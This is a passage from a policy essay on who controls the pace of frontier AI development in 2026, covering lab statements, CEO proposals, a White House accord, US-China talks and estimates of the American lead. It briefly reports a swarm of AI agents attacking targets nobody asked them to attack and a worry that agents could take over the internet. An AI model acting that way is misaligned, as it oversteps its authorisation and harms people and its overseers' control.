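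Jedlička reads Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. That assumption is more plausible late in the process than early. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, those workers would gain most by organising while employers still need them.

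## The race among AI developers

Some of the workers with that kind of leverage build AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that develop frontier models (the most capable AI systems) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. The statement said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately.

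As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories wanted the means to bring about a stop or a pause, but didn't ask for one. They believed those means didn't yet exist. If they were right, nobody controlled the pace of AI development that summer, even if some wanted to. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, so that everyone would know of it and know that the others knew. A coalition can hardly form without such common knowledge.

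We have to specify the outcome before asking who controls it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in some jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability. By that definition, a company that finishes a model but keeps it in-house hasn't slowed the pace, though its customers might think it has. So we are asking who, if anyone, determined how fast the frontier advanced in the second half of 2026.

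### What the leaders said they wanted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had become much better at helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

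His plan had three parts. Anthropic would immediately begin giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, since some such agreements would be legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

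Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said his company would adopt the evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the idea, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest labs as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Other leaders also supported his proposal, but there was no formal agreement to slow down as of August, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*.

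By the criterion of intention, the pace looks like nobody's doing. Each company tries to build better models than its rivals, and the speed of the whole field is a by-product, as the loss of 70 was for the producers. But some people value the speed itself. President Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he calls almost completely good, though he also says that people have to watch it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports both remarks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the White House's preferred name for AI.)

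One such participant is enough for the criterion of preference to fail. If Trump would be worse off by his own standards at any slower pace, then no slower pace Pareto-dominates the present one. A slower pace might also hurt someone outside the industry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a patient in that position has reason to fear any delay.

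Whether the developers would all prefer a slower race depends on the terms. Suppose three companies compete for a prize worth 100. At full speed, there is a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leading company has a 50% chance of winning and the other two have 25% each. Slowing down cuts the risk to 5%, but it may also make the leader harder to overtake, which might raise its 50% chance of winning to 70%.

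| | Leader's expected gain | Each rival's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Slower, with the same chances of winning | 47.5 | 23.75 | 95 |
| Slower, with the leader harder to overtake | 66.5 | 14.25 | 95 |

The two slower races are equally safe and have the same total value, but only one is better for all three companies. In the other, the leader gains 26.5 and each rival loses 5.75. The leader could compensate both rivals if the law allowed such payments and the companies could agree on an amount.

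This gives rivals a reason to be wary even of a sincere proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for a slower race, and that the company was preparing to go public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would suit it. If he is right, Anthropic wants something like the last row of the table. The proposal alone can't show whether he is right, because either a company worried about disaster or one protecting its lead could have made it.

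By the end of November the two largest proposals had also diverged, although the leaders behind them agreed that the race should slow down. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wanted a law barring companies from training or deploying models beyond thresholds set by a government agency unless they had adequate safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise in steps as companies proved that they could manage the risks of each level. They didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

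### Who would have to agree

On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips for training them. This group is much smaller than the group of owners on Alexander's lake.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of what the companies signed. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an independent auditor and to have a board committee oversee all this. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

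The accord's promises don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke a promise would violate no law, although the administration calls the accord "morally binding".

The accord could still make a later agreement on speed easier, because companies would already have auditors who could check that everyone was keeping to it. But in its present form it gives them little reason to trust one another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company's auditor reports to its own board, so rivals may learn very little.

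Labs would also have difficulty agreeing on what to measure. Pachocki has suggested that they adopt a shared limit on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and not go past it until they can understand and monitor what their models do. He concedes that the score doesn't directly track the tasks people care about and that labs calculate it differently. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score. A limit on AI might cover only what the parties can check, as the test ban of 1963 did.

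The United States and China have promised even less about speed, and nothing they have agreed to limits their spending on AI. In September they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published texts, which are nearly identical. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that the American side wanted the talks to cover best practices for testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgement in control. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the written statements after their meeting didn't include this.

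The number of parties that would have to agree depends on the route. The American developers could make a pact among themselves, but it would need to cover more companies than signed the accord. Thinking Machines didn't sign, for instance, although the employees' statement counts it as a frontier company. A pact might also conflict with competition law, which is presumably part of why Amodei called some forms of coordination legally difficult.

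A law would avoid both problems, because one government could bind every developer in its territory. The American government had already intervened by July. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials assessed what it could do. These measures show that a few officials could disrupt the plans of two leading companies within weeks, but they only concerned who could use finished models. Training a new model is easier to hide, so they don't prove that the government could stop a company from doing it.

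Congress and the president may already form a coalition that could slow American development, by passing a law that the companies would obey. Whether they could slow development everywhere depends on China. The AI Futures Project first published a plan in which countries reach an agreement before any serious domestic regulation, but has since suggested that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. That would need fewer parties at first, and would work as long as nobody else caught up.

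### How soon others would fill the gap

Anthropic gave some indication of what one company can do alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay would last at least six weeks, and he said that no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safeguards. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. UA.News, which describes these measures, adds that Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement.

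How much a delay by one company slows the frontier depends on how far behind its nearest rival is. Suppose Anthropic is four weeks ahead and delays by six. The rival then reaches the next level of capability two weeks before Anthropic, and the world gets there four weeks later than it would have. In the last two weeks of its delay, Anthropic loses the lead without slowing the frontier any further. If Anthropic waited a year, the world would still get there only four weeks later. Because the rival makes up for any delay beyond the first four weeks, a company becomes more replaceable the longer it stays away.

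The same reasoning applies to all the American companies together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months. An American halt could therefore delay the next level of AI by about that long, and extending the halt wouldn't delay it any further.

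Chinese companies might not be able to keep up their present pace. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that have worked elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation takes about 6.5 months off that lead. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too.

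Having 16 times as much computing power means being four doublings ahead, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months. By this rough calculation, American companies that gave up half the computing power they use for new models would eventually lose about three months of a lead that is now six or seven. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose nearly all of it, unless Chinese companies gained less from following them. ChinaTalk concludes that material limits would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. It sees this as a reason to think the country could regulate AI without an agreement with China.

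The lead may be longer or shorter than these estimates. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months, so the ChinaTalk article would add about two months to the lead. Anthropic also says that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. But Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. An AI that does this well can help to build its own successor, so the lead may be shortest in the area that worries Amodei most.

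The United States could probably delay frontier AI development by several months on its own. A delay of several years would almost certainly require China's agreement or a way to stop Chinese companies from catching up.

### A trap or a default?

The companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that American AI leaders were coming to agree that progress might soon need to slow, but that no lab could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In its November statement, OpenAI similarly argued for common rules because a careful company would lose out to competitors that ignored the risks. On this reading, the developers are like the ten producers, and nobody controls the pace.

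Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the trap reading, since the company slowed down alone. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and a company with a lead can spare a few weeks more easily than one without. The evidence would be stronger if a company stopped for six months and kept its customers and staff, or if its rivals stopped too.

Rivals do sometimes follow, as when Altman matched Amodei's offer on evaluators almost at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he deliberately encourages this by asking candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A single company could then affect the pace of development by being imitated, even if others would make up for everything it withheld. So far,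 though, the clearest example is a promise to admit evaluators, which costs much less than leaving computers idle.

Karpf rejects the idea that this is inevitable. He sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money because no regulation stops them, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. This is close to what Mills called default, in which people who could decide an outcome fail to decide it. The people in this case are few and easy to identify. They have described the danger in print, so they can't claim to be unaware of it, and in September several of them signed the same document, which set no limit on the pace of AI development.

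Two things count against calling the race a default by the whole circle. First, the members want different things, so, as Dahl objected to Mills, we can't infer from their combined power what they could do together. Second, Trump, who has the most power over American companies, has made a decision. He could ask Congress for a limit and says he doesn't want one. By leaving the pace alone, he is exercising whatever control he has over it, so his inaction is more accurately called a policy than a default. The same would be true of Ingham's autocrat if he took an interest in monetary policy and liked it as it was. The heads of the companies are in a different position, because they say that they want a change and that they can't make it by themselves.

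The public may also control the pace through Congress. If so, the pace would change if enough voters wanted it to. Some politicians are already trying to slow it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the public is largely wary of the industry. But voters can only control the pace if Congress acts quickly enough to affect it. In September Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and Congress often takes years to pass a law. Voters may therefore be able to control AI policy in the long run but unable to control the pace in a particular year.

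The way companies lobby would help decide between the trap and the default. Each of the ten producers would vote for a rule forbidding all of them to expand, because each would gain 7. If the developers are in the same trap, they should support a law that slows all of them, even if someone else drafted it. Amodei has asked for such a law. Support from a company that was behind would be stronger evidence, since the leader might favour the law to keep its lead. If the companies praised pacing in public but lobbied against every bill that contained a limit, it would be hard to believe that they were trapped.

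It would also help to know how a national limit affected development elsewhere. Suppose the United States slowed its companies for a year. If Chinese companies also slowed because they lacked models to learn from, the US government could have changed the outcome all along. If they instead passed the American frontier after seven months and kept going, the US government could have delayed the outcome by only seven months, and anything more would depend on an agreement that neither government has yet offered.

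On the evidence up to early December 2026, whether anyone controls the pace of AI development depends on the size of the change. No company could have slowed the frontier for long by itself. A few people in Washington could probably have slowed it by some months, and the most powerful of them preferred not to. For a slowdown of several years, there was no coalition ready to act and no agreed way to check on its members, so the pace over that period comes closest to being under nobody's control. The people involved may still be able to organise, but their leverage could shrink if they wait, as Kulveit and colleagues expect will happen to workers in general. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.
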